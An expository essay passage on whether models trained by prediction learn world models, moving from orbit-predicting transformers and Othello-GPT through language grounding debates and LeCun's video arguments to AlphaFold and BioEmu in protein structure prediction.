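In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicted where planets would be without explaining why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict planetary positions has also learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planetary positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

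The researchers tested the network's inductive bias, which is how a learner tends to extrapolate from a few examples. A Newtonian learner would extrapolate from a system's state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each labelling points on orbits with a different simple function of that state. They trained copies of the network a little further on each dataset and compared the predictions for other orbits. The predictions often differed for orbits in similar states and agreed for orbits in very different ones. A network extrapolating from the Newtonian state would have made nearly the same predictions for nearly identical states every time.

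Next they trained the network to predict the force in Newton's law, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$. After seeing the true force at 1% of points in our solar system, it predicted the remaining forces poorly. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 other systems and used a program to search for short formulas that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including one in which the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Three of the five didn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true state.

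The test of force across many systems is harder than it looks, though, because force depends on the planet's mass, which an orbit hardly reveals. If $m_2$ is that mass, the planet's acceleration is $F/m_2 = Gm_1/r^2$, which doesn't depend on $m_2$. Around a sun that barely moves, a heavy planet and a light one can follow identical paths under very different forces, so the path alone is enough to work out the acceleration but not the force. This doesn't explain formulas that leave out distance, or the failure in our own solar system, where the sample forces indirectly supply the planets' masses.

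Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic cause in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun, into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. To an untrained network, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two random words. Even after training, a linear probe could recover positions from the tokens' internal codes with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. This makes an inverse-square law very hard to find, because the network needs reliable distances to learn it.

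The bins are also coarse. The expression $x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1$, which measured the apple's acceleration, gives about 0.0145 Earth–sun distances for weekly positions of a planet on the Earth's orbit, and one bin is 0.0143 wide. Rounding can therefore hide a week's acceleration completely, so the network has to rely on longer stretches of the orbit.

Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the positions during training, because otherwise small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two:

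$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a(\vec r_t)\,(\Delta t)^2$$

This is the apple formula rearranged, with the acceleration $\vec a$ depending on the current position. When the network could use only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force from its activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The network with 100 positions was fitting an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. It predicted better than the network with two, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

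So with a long history of positions, the network could predict orbits without computing forces, at least in a world where every orbit is an ellipse. If a passing star disturbed the planet, an ellipse would no longer predict its path well, but the force law would still apply. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that computes forces would do better in such unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this.

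Their success also depended on knowing the answer in advance. They chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, and they simplified the world so that every planet orbited an identical sun. A probe can only test for quantities that researchers have already thought of, and the network never produced a written law. An earlier project by Lemos and colleagues, which Vafa and colleagues cite, recovered the gravitational law from orbital data, but with Newton's laws of motion built into the network. The researchers who filmed balls falling from a bridge had likewise specified the kind of equation their algorithm should find.

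### What a capable agent must contain

These networks only had to continue a record. A system that pursues many different goals faces a stricter requirement, according to a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The theorem covers an agent that chooses actions in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern what happens never change. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

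The theorem states that an outsider can then recover the environment's probabilities just by giving the agent goals and observing its choices. If an action leads from one state to another with probability $p$, the outsider's estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, an outsider learns about the agent's environment by offering it bets. Suppose a robot has a sticky switch that turns on a lamp 30% of the time. The outsider lets the robot choose between two goals. One is to press a red button and then have the lamp come on at most $k$ times in 100 tries. The other is to press a green button and then have it come on more than $k$ times. If $k$ is 10, a competent robot presses green, and if $k$ is 60, it presses red. Its choice changes from green to red when $k$ is near 30, so the outsider learns the switch's reliability without seeing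 the lamp. Similar bets about every other action and state reveal the rest of the environment.

An agent without this information couldn't choose well, however its builders had trained it. The theorem therefore supports the sceptics' claim that a competent AI needs a world model, but not their claim that the model must approach a total simulation. The states can be as coarse as "lamp on" and "lamp off", in which case the recovered probabilities contain nothing about electrons.

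Even at the chosen level of detail, the model can have gaps. With a failure rate of 10% and goals of 101 steps, the formula limits the error to about 0.075 for an event that happens half the time. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. Such an agent could be wrong about rare events, including disasters, and still meet the theorem's standard. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate results need not contain a recoverable model.

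The result is about information, so it doesn't imply that the agent stores a table of probabilities or runs a simulation before it acts. It also leaves open whether the agent learned from records, experiments or a simulator. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. Other researchers cite the theorem more freely. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), for instance, cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. Whether that is true of a real system depends on how closely the system meets the theorem's conditions. The shortest-route taxi network is not a counterexample, because it fails at almost any trip with a few detours.

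### Where shortcuts survive

Vafa and colleagues also ran their inductive-bias test on Othello, and the result seems to contradict the earlier probes. They gave each board position a random label and checked whether a network applied the same label when other games reached that board. A transformer trained on Othello games did this no more consistently than one not trained on any games (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect). It was also worse at distinguishing different boards.

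A further experiment helps to explain this. The researchers trained a network to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the true one. A network that only has to predict legal moves can treat two such boards as the same. These networks may also have been weaker than Othello-GPT, since by the researchers' count their top predictions were legal about 90% of the time.

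Othello-GPT takes some shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research as finding that the network first updates its board, then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still changed the network's moves at this stage, which suggests that it uses both methods.

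Passive records can therefore teach a network a great deal about a world that nobody has described to it, including an Othello board it never saw. How much it learns depends on what its predictions require. If two situations always lead to the same next token, training does little to make the network distinguish them. Training also won't remove a shortcut that always works in the records. More records of the same kind won't reveal the shortcut, and a network that relies on it can still score well on them. Random walks showed the network more of Manhattan than shortest routes did because they included turns that sensible drivers avoid. In the real world, getting records of actions people normally avoid usually requires an experiment in which someone takes them deliberately.

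## Language models: what text conveys about the physical world and what it leaves out

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns by next-token prediction as the Othello and Manhattan networks did, but from much of the text on the public internet. That text also records a world, because what people wrote depends on what they had seen, handled or measured. The word "ice" often appears near "cold" because ice is cold, and timetables show longer journeys to more distant towns. A network can therefore predict text better if it learns some of the structure of that world.

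Text can convey a surprising amount about the physical world. Suppose a learner doesn't know what a town is, but reads the distance in kilometres between each pair of ten named towns. A flat map of the towns has 20 coordinates. Sliding the map in two directions or turning it changes no distance, so three of these numbers are arbitrary and the learner has 17 to find. The 45 distances between the towns are enough to work out the shape of the map, with 28 left over for catching mistakes.

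But the mirror image of the map has exactly the same distances, and more text only partly resolves the ambiguity. Somebody may have written that one town lies east of another, that the sun rises in the east, and that east is on the right of a person facing north, but people in a mirror-image world would write the same sentences. The learner could answer every written question about the towns correctly and still not know which way to point, while a glance at a labelled map would show the direction.

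Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a map of this kind inside a language model in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the names of tens of thousands of places to Llama 2, a family of models that Meta had trained on text alone, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' activations. For places around the world, probes on the largest model reached an $R^2$ of about 0.91 on names not used to train them. For places within New York City the figure was only about 0.36, presumably because people write far more about which country a city is in than about which corner a shop is on. Other probes recovered when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out. The models could have learned some of this from coordinates and dates printed in encyclopedias, but they would still have learned it from text.

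### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Many critics think such a map, however accurate, isn't about anything. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case for this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish form, the written or spoken signs themselves, from meaning, which they define as the relation between those signs and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, because the intentions aren't in the training data.

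"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. It can handle small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it congratulates her and she doesn't notice the switch. Then she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help her, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are and has never seen a similar exchange on the cable.

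The story combines a prediction with a definition. The prediction, that the octopus will fail, depends on what came down the cable. Two castaways probably never discussed bears, but the internet contains a great deal of advice on them, some of it from people who have encountered one. When Bender and Koller gave a version of the islander's plea to GPT-2, an early language model, the replies were useless, but later models give sensible advice. The definition is that understanding requires connecting words to something other than words. This is harder to test, because someone who accepts it can say that even a perfect answer from the octopus shows no understanding.

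David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against a more general claim that language models don't think because they lack senses and genuine thought requires them. He rejects the premise that thought requires senses. He asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental images, and argues that it could still judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Because such a being seems coherent, he treats it as possible unless someone finds a hidden component of all thought that depends on the senses. He considers several candidates, including the theory that people build every concept out of sensory experience, which is well supported for "red" but poorly supported for "two".

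Chalmers calls this a brisk overview, and it will not convince people who distrust arguments based on what they can imagine. He then gives the pure thinker the ability to read and write, a step that matters more for language models. He argues that from enough sentences about Barack Obama, it could come to think about Obama himself, because the name reached it through a chain of speakers that began with him. People today refer to Aristotle in the same way. On this view, text is already connected to the world through the senses of the people who wrote it.

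Chalmers thinks such a being still could not fully grasp "red" or "dancing", and perhaps not space either. Much like the learner with the mirror-image map, it would know mainly structure, for example that orange lies between red and yellow. Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses is no reason to deny that existing language models think, not that they do think. *Language writ large*, a 2025 article, takes a less favorable view of the models, holding that they have no sensorimotor grounding at all. It suggests that some of the coherence of their writing may come from constraints inherent in human language, which show up only in very large amounts of text.

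### Colour for people who have never seen it

People blind from birth offer a limited comparison with language models, since they can touch, hear and move. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University studied what blind people know about how things look. In a 2019 experiment, 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour.

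Colour is an odd exception, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. Their mistakes suggested that they were working out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. In a second study, from 2021, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to name yellow as the colour of a banana, but they reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations.

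So the blind participants had learned more from conversation about how colour works than about which colours things have. A language model, by contrast, has encountered the colour of bananas in print far more often than anyone hears it mentioned. It also learns some of the structure of colour. In a 2021 study, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' internal codes for colour words with a chart that places colours close together if they look alike to people. They found a clear resemblance, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. Chalmers describes work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which the arrangement of colours in a model trained on text was nearly the same as in one also trained on images.

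### Rating 4,442 words

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes that researchers approach the dispute about grounding empirically, by looking for measurable differences between what text-only and grounded systems have learned. If they find none, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the question at hand.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, with people as the grounded system. Psychologists had already asked people to rate thousands of words on qualities such as how pleasant each word is, how easily it calls up a mental picture, or how much they experience what it refers to through hearing or with their legs. The researchers had language models rate about 4,442 of these words using the same instructions. They then calculated how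 closely the models' ranking of the words matched the human ranking, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the study, tested GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on text, and GPT-4, which was also trained on images.

| What the words were rated for | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
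| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The published study added two Google models, one trained on text and one on text and images. According to *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), the models matched people best on features that don't involve the senses, less well on sensory features and least well on movement. The models trained on images did better on how concrete a word is and how easily people can picture it.

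Images may explain part of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but probably not all of it. In the early version of the paper, which compared the models on 18 kinds of rating, GPT-4 tended to improve more on ratings more closely related to vision, with a correlation of 0.77. But the researchers acknowledge that the two models also differed in other ways that OpenAI had not published, and GPT-4's improvement on the ratings for feet and legs can hardly have come mainly from pictures.

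The published title also overstates the failure. People disagree about these ratings, so the early version also compared single runs of each model with individual people. By that standard, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on five of the eleven sensory and movement ratings, including sight, touch, and use of the hands and arms. It fell short on hearing, smell, and use of most body parts.

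Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a narrow task, can reduce the remaining difference. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that fine-tuning a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its performance. The ratings may have supplied missing information, or the model may have already had the information and learned how people use the scale.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that how closely language models' answers match people's depends heavily on how the question is asked. It tested 21 models on abstract concepts, which people tend to describe in terms of feelings, bodily states and social situations. When the models freely listed properties of each concept, their answers correlated with people's at 0.37 at most, against a ceiling of more than 0.9 for people. When asked for ratings, they came closer to people. The researchers also examined Google's Gemma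 models with sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activations into separate features, and found some features related to the senses, inner states and social life. The models may therefore have learned more about these matters than their lists of properties show.

Ratings like these are weak evidence of whether a model can predict physical events. A person can disagree with the average person about how much a ball has to do with feet and still know what happens when someone kicks a ball.

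### Predicting the result of an action

According to Brown University (2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models lack world models. He wants AI systems to have them so that they can plan.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict the result of an action in simulated environments that communicate entirely in text. These included ALFWorld, a household where an agent can open cupboards and move objects, and SciWorld, a set of simple science experiments. Given the history so far and the next action, the model had to produce the environment's reply exactly. With no examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65% of the time in ALFWorld and 57% in SciWorld. Three examples raised these figures to 77% and 73%, and raised GPT-5's accuracy in SciWorld from 13% to 49%. GPT-5 is unlikely to have learned that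 much science from three examples, so much of the difficulty must have been in guessing the environment's wording.

The researchers then fine-tuned a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 recorded sessions from each of these environments. It reached 99.9% in ALFWorld and 98.6% in SciWorld. The large models had learned roughly how households work from general text, but the small model needed records of actions and their results to learn how this particular household works.

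Even then, the model needed to know the starting state. A closed drawer in ALFWorld may contain a spoon or nothing, and the agent can't learn which from anything it has read. The researchers therefore gave the model a full description of the house at the start. They couldn't do the same for WebShop, a simulated online shop whose search results vary enormously, and there the model reached only 79%. The difference also affected agents that worked out a series of actions inside the model and then repeated it in the real environment. In ALFWorld, they succeeded 59% of the time, nearly as often as agents that worked there directly (62%). In WebShop, they succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 30% for agents that worked there directly.

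### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun thinks that the physical world is better learned from video. His most quoted argument compares a language model's training text with what a small child sees. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put all the text on the internet at roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, which a person would need about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old, he said, has taken in about the same amount through vision alone. The arithmetic appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a report on an earlier interview. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

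$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

LeCun's earlier comparisons favoured the child by much more. In December 2023, according to Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, he calculated that a two-year-old had seen 30 times as much data as a language model trained on. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he puts a four-year-old's total at $10^{15}$ bytes, 50 times the $2\times10^{13}$ bytes of text. He has since raised his figure for the text fivefold and cut his figure for the optic nerves from 20 megabytes a second to 2. The lower figure seems sounder, because Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which makes 2.5 megabytes for two eyes. But LeCun drew the same conclusion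 when the ratio was 50 as he does now that it is 1, so his conclusion can't rest on the ratio.

The number of bytes in a source is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. High-definition video at 30 frames a second takes up about 190 megabytes a second before compression. Streaming services send it at well under one megabyte a second, and viewers hardly notice the difference, because most of each frame repeats the one before. Text is less redundant, and even the best compression programs shrink it only about tenfold. The retina also reduces what the eye sends to the brain, combining the signals of about 100 million light-sensitive cells into about a million optic nerve fibres. Even after this reduction, a child who looks at the same kitchen for an hour receives about 7 billion bytes but learns few new facts about kitchens.

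LeCun agrees that video is redundant but considers this an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs data in which some parts help predict others. Video is full of such regularities, such as that objects continue to exist behind other objects and that unsupported cups fall. This is a good argument about regularities that appear everywhere, but a weaker one about particular facts and about laws whose effects are noticeable only under special conditions. Someone could look around a house for four years without seeing Mercury's orbit, whereas a few pages of text can describe both the orbit and the theory that explains it.

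Blind children pose a further problem for the comparison. They receive almost none of the $10^{14}$ bytes, yet through touch, hearing and a lot of experimenting they learn that things fall, that cups hold water and how to pour it. Sighted children experiment too. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw one toy after another on the floor and watch each one fall. A helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just learned. This suggests that what children do matters at least as much as how many bytes they receive.

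LeCun's other point is that children learn from far less experience than machines do. In *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水*, 林 reports a debate in which Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, accepted that language models learn slowly but denied that this limits how capable they can become. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. But AlphaGo could play as many practice games as it needed, and nobody can generate new facts about the physical world that way.

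### Learning from video without predicting pixels

Next-token prediction suits text because a model can give a probability to every possible next word. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, a model can't predict exactly what will come into view. If it has to predict each pixel anyway, it produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

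LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is a form of coarse-graining that the network learns. An encoder turns a piece of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses them to predict the numbers for a missing or future piece. The two train together, so the encoder tends to keep predictable details, such as the path of a thrown ball, and drop unpredictable ones, such as the flicker of leaves behind it. The main danger is that the encoder will output the same numbers for every video, which would make the predictions perfect but useless, so the training has to prevent this.

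The most detailed results come from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms and data on their movements, so that it could predict the result of a movement. To reach a goal shown in a photograph, the system predicted the results of many possible movements, made the one whose predicted result was closest to the goal, and repeated the process. Meta reported that the system successfully picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

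The system learned how things tend to move from the million hours of video, but it could learn what its own actions would do only from the 62 hours that included the arms' movements, which is very little data. A million hours is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the system learned to move cups and boxes, not to clear a table. The network was fairly small, so this doesn't show the limit of learning from video, but it does suggest that children's advantage doesn't come from watching for more hours.

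LeCun also says that V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. The published evidence was mixed in 2025. The IntPhys test pairs possible scenes with impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. An earlier V-JEPA made larger prediction errors on the impossible scene in 98% of pairs. On IntPhys 2, a harder test Meta released alongside V-JEPA 2, most models Meta tried did little better than guessing, while people got nearly everything right.

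### What more text would not supply

Some researchers expect developers to run short of public text, but certain kinds of knowledge would be missing even if the supply were endless.

Much practical skill has never been written down, even where the science behind it has. To turn a bicycle left, a rider first steers slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Physicists have published the equations, but most cyclists do this without knowing it, and reading about it doesn't teach anyone to ride. Video shows how a skilled person moves, but measuring how hard they push requires sensors on the hands or the tool. A learner then has to practise and learn from the result of each attempt. A simulator can replace much of that practice if its builders know the relevant physics well enough. Language models may give AI systems a head start in learning such skills, since Chalmers reports that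 researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt a text-only model's internal codes for controlling a body.

Private facts, such as a factory's repair log, a patient's scans or the contents of a drawer, usually exist already, but only in one place. An AI system can obtain them by using a sensor or asking, if the owner agrees, and can sometimes infer them from an experiment. It can't get them from a simulation, because they are part of the starting state that the simulation has to be given. To make use of some of this data, LeCun has proposed a project called Tapestry, in which each country or company would train a model on its own data and share only the model's parameters, which a central server would average. This could share patterns that appear in many private collections, such as how a certain pump tends to fail, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether a particular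 factory's pump is about to fail.

Recent events are an easier problem. A model's training data stops on some date, but the model can search the web for later news, and sensors can detect events that no journalist has covered. Simulation helps only when the earlier state and the rules are well known, so it can calculate the position of Mars tonight from last year's data but not the winner of yesterday's election.

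The last gap consists of measurements that nobody has made. If no one has given a new compound to a patient, no text records its effect on patients. Chemists know the rules well enough to calculate some properties, such as the compound's approximate shape, but generally not its effect on an illness, so they need an experiment to find that out. They can at least use text to help choose the experiment. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and that other papers reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. Hardly anyone had connected the two groups. He suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing any laboratory work, but nobody knew whether it helped until doctors gave it to patients a few years later.

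## Protein structure: predicted from a database, with simulation filling gaps

Proteins carry oxygen, contract muscles and speed up most of the chemical reactions in living things. Each is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines much of what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, cheaply from genes, but finding one protein's shape in a laboratory takes months to years. By 2021, they knew billions of sequences but the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

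Protein folding looks like an ideal problem for simulation. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen concluded from his experiments that the sequence alone determines the shape, at least for a small protein in its usual surroundings. The sequence is therefore the only information needed about a particular protein, and the rest is ordinary physics. Anyone who could simulate that physics could in principle predict the shape without records of other proteins.

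### Levinthal's argument

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. A chain of 100 amino acids has 99 links, with two places to twist for each link. If each twist had only three settings, the number of possible shapes would be

$$3^{198} \approx 3\times10^{94}$$

Trying all the possible shapes at ten trillion a second would take about $3\times10^{81}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old. Yet many small proteins fold in a fraction of a second.

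This rules out blind search, for computers as well as proteins, but not prediction. If each twist's best setting didn't depend on the others, 594 trials would be enough to find them all. The twists do affect one another, so folding is harder than that. But the forces between atoms pull a partly folded chain towards lower-energy shapes, so the chain never visits most of the others.

### Simulating every atom

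Molecular dynamics simulates those forces. The program starts with a position for every atom in the protein and the surrounding water. A force field, a set of formulas for how atoms attract and repel each other, gives the force on each atom. Each atom's last two positions and its acceleration then determine its next position, just as they did for the planets under Newton's law. Force fields are approximations that chemists have fitted partly to experiments, because full quantum calculations would take far too much computation.

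As with the glass of water, each step covers about a femtosecond. Simulating a millisecond therefore takes about $10^{12}$ steps, and a computer that completes 1,000 steps a second would need 32 years.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built a supercomputer called Anton for this work. *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010) used very long simulations to study how proteins fold and change shape. John Jumper, who later led the AlphaFold project, was a co-author. The best-known result came a year later in *How fast-folding proteins fold*, by Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues. They simulated 12 small proteins for between 100 microseconds and a millisecond each, using the same force field for all. The proteins repeatedly folded into the shapes that laboratories had measured.

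This is strong evidence that approximate physics can fold a protein without a database of shapes. But the longest of the 12 chains had only 80 amino acids, and the researchers had picked proteins that fold unusually fast. Many proteins have several hundred amino acids, so each step of the simulation would involve more atoms. Some also take seconds or longer to fold, which would require at least a thousand times as many steps.

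### What related sequences reveal

*Starting at Go* recounts that by around 2010 it was becoming clear that physics alone would not predict protein structures to atomic accuracy, and researchers had begun to turn to statistics. One of their main sources was the evolutionary record in the sequences of related proteins.

Suppose that a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 47, and that their attraction helps to hold the protein together. A mutation that makes position 12 negative pushes the two apart, and animals that inherit it tend to leave fewer descendants. A second mutation that makes position 47 positive repairs the damage. After a long time, the same protein in different species might look like this:

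```
             position 12    position 47
species A         +              -
species B         +              -
species C         -              +
species D         +              -
species E         -              +
```

Either position can have a positive or a negative charge, but the two charges are always opposite. If this pattern holds across many species, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, even though they are 35 places apart in the chain.

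The inference can fail because two positions can vary together without touching. Closely related species may share both amino acids only because they inherited them from the same ancestor. And if position 12 touches 47 and 47 touches 80, then 12 and 80 may also vary together. Distinguishing these cases from real contacts takes many sequences from distant relatives.

A list of which parts of a protein chain are in contact limits the chain's shape, much as a list of distances between ten towns limits their arrangement on a map. Both lists also fit the mirror image equally well. AlphaFold learned which version of a protein is correct by training on the coordinates of real proteins.

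### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is a neural network that takes a protein's amino acid sequence, related sequences from other species and, where available, the known shapes of similar proteins. Its first part builds a table of how each pair of amino acids is related in space. It revises the table partly by considering amino acids three at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. Its second part turns the table into positions for the atoms.

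DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by the end of April 2018. It also used an earlier version's predictions for about 350,000 other sequences, keeping only the confident ones. AlphaFold searches for a protein's relatives in several databases, the largest of which covers about 2.2 billion sequences.

AlphaFold's main test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition held every two years since 1994. Teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best team's was 2.8. The measure excludes the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in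 protein structure prediction* (2021). AlphaFold also did well on 3,144 newer protein chains without a close match in its training data, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. Its second part starts with all the amino acids at a single point and moves them as separate pieces, often breaking the chain, which a folding protein doesn't do. The program uses a force field only at the end, to tidy up the bonds, and Jumper and colleagues found that this doesn't make the predictions more accurate. A prediction for a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

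The structures in the database sometimes contain information that a simulation of the protein chain would lack. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that holds oxygen in blood. AlphaFold can predict their shapes without being given the haem, because it learned from structures that included one. A simulation that started from the sequence alone would leave out the haem and probably get the shape wrong.

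AlphaFold needs so little computation because it learned from protein structures that researchers had already determined by experiment. If each of the 100,000 known structures took only six months to determine, together they took 50,000 years of laboratory work. AlphaFold is therefore poor evidence that AI can do without experiments, although people often cite it as such.

### Where the records run out

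AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than about 100 adds little. The 2021 version was also much less accurate on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other kinds of chain. Later systems directly predict the structure of complexes made of different chains.

Movement is harder to predict. AlphaFold predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, but many proteins work by changing shape. Adenylate kinase, for example, closes around two small molecules, helps them react and opens again to release the products. The data bank contains both shapes, but they don't show how much time the enzyme spends in each or how quickly it switches. Laboratories can measure both, but only slowly and for a few proteins at a time.

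Researchers express the proportions as a difference in free energy. If a protein spends a fraction $p_A$ of its time in shape A and $p_B$ in shape B, then

$$\Delta G = -k_BT\,\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature, $k_BT$ is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), so an error of 1 kcal/mol makes the ratio wrong by a factor of about five. A protein that really divides its time equally between two shapes could come out as 84% in one and 16% in the other.

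### BioEmu: simulation in place of missing measurements

*Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's BioEmu, which is meant to predict the proportions in which a protein's different shapes occur. It starts with random positions and removes the randomness in 30 to 50 steps until a protein shape remains. Repeating this thousands of times gives a collection in which common shapes should appear more often than rare ones. BioEmu generates each shape separately, so it doesn't show how one turns into another.

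The researchers first trained it on structures that AlphaFold had predicted, grouped so that similar sequences came with different shapes. They then trained it on molecular dynamics simulations of thousands of proteins, totaling more than 200 milliseconds of simulated time. Finally, they adjusted it to match laboratory measurements of the stability of about 500,000 mutant proteins.

Natural selection has removed most of the proteins that don't work, so natural sequences include few examples of them, just as the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan contained no wrong turns. The mutants supply such examples because experimenters made them deliberately, including many whose mutations weaken the fold.

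On about 100 proteins known to change shape, BioEmu found between roughly 55% and 90% of the measured shapes, depending on the kind of change. A shape counted as found if at least 0.1% of the samples came close to it, so this doesn't test whether BioEmu predicts the shapes in the right proportions. *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025) warns that methods tested mainly on finding known changes may also predict movement that doesn't happen.

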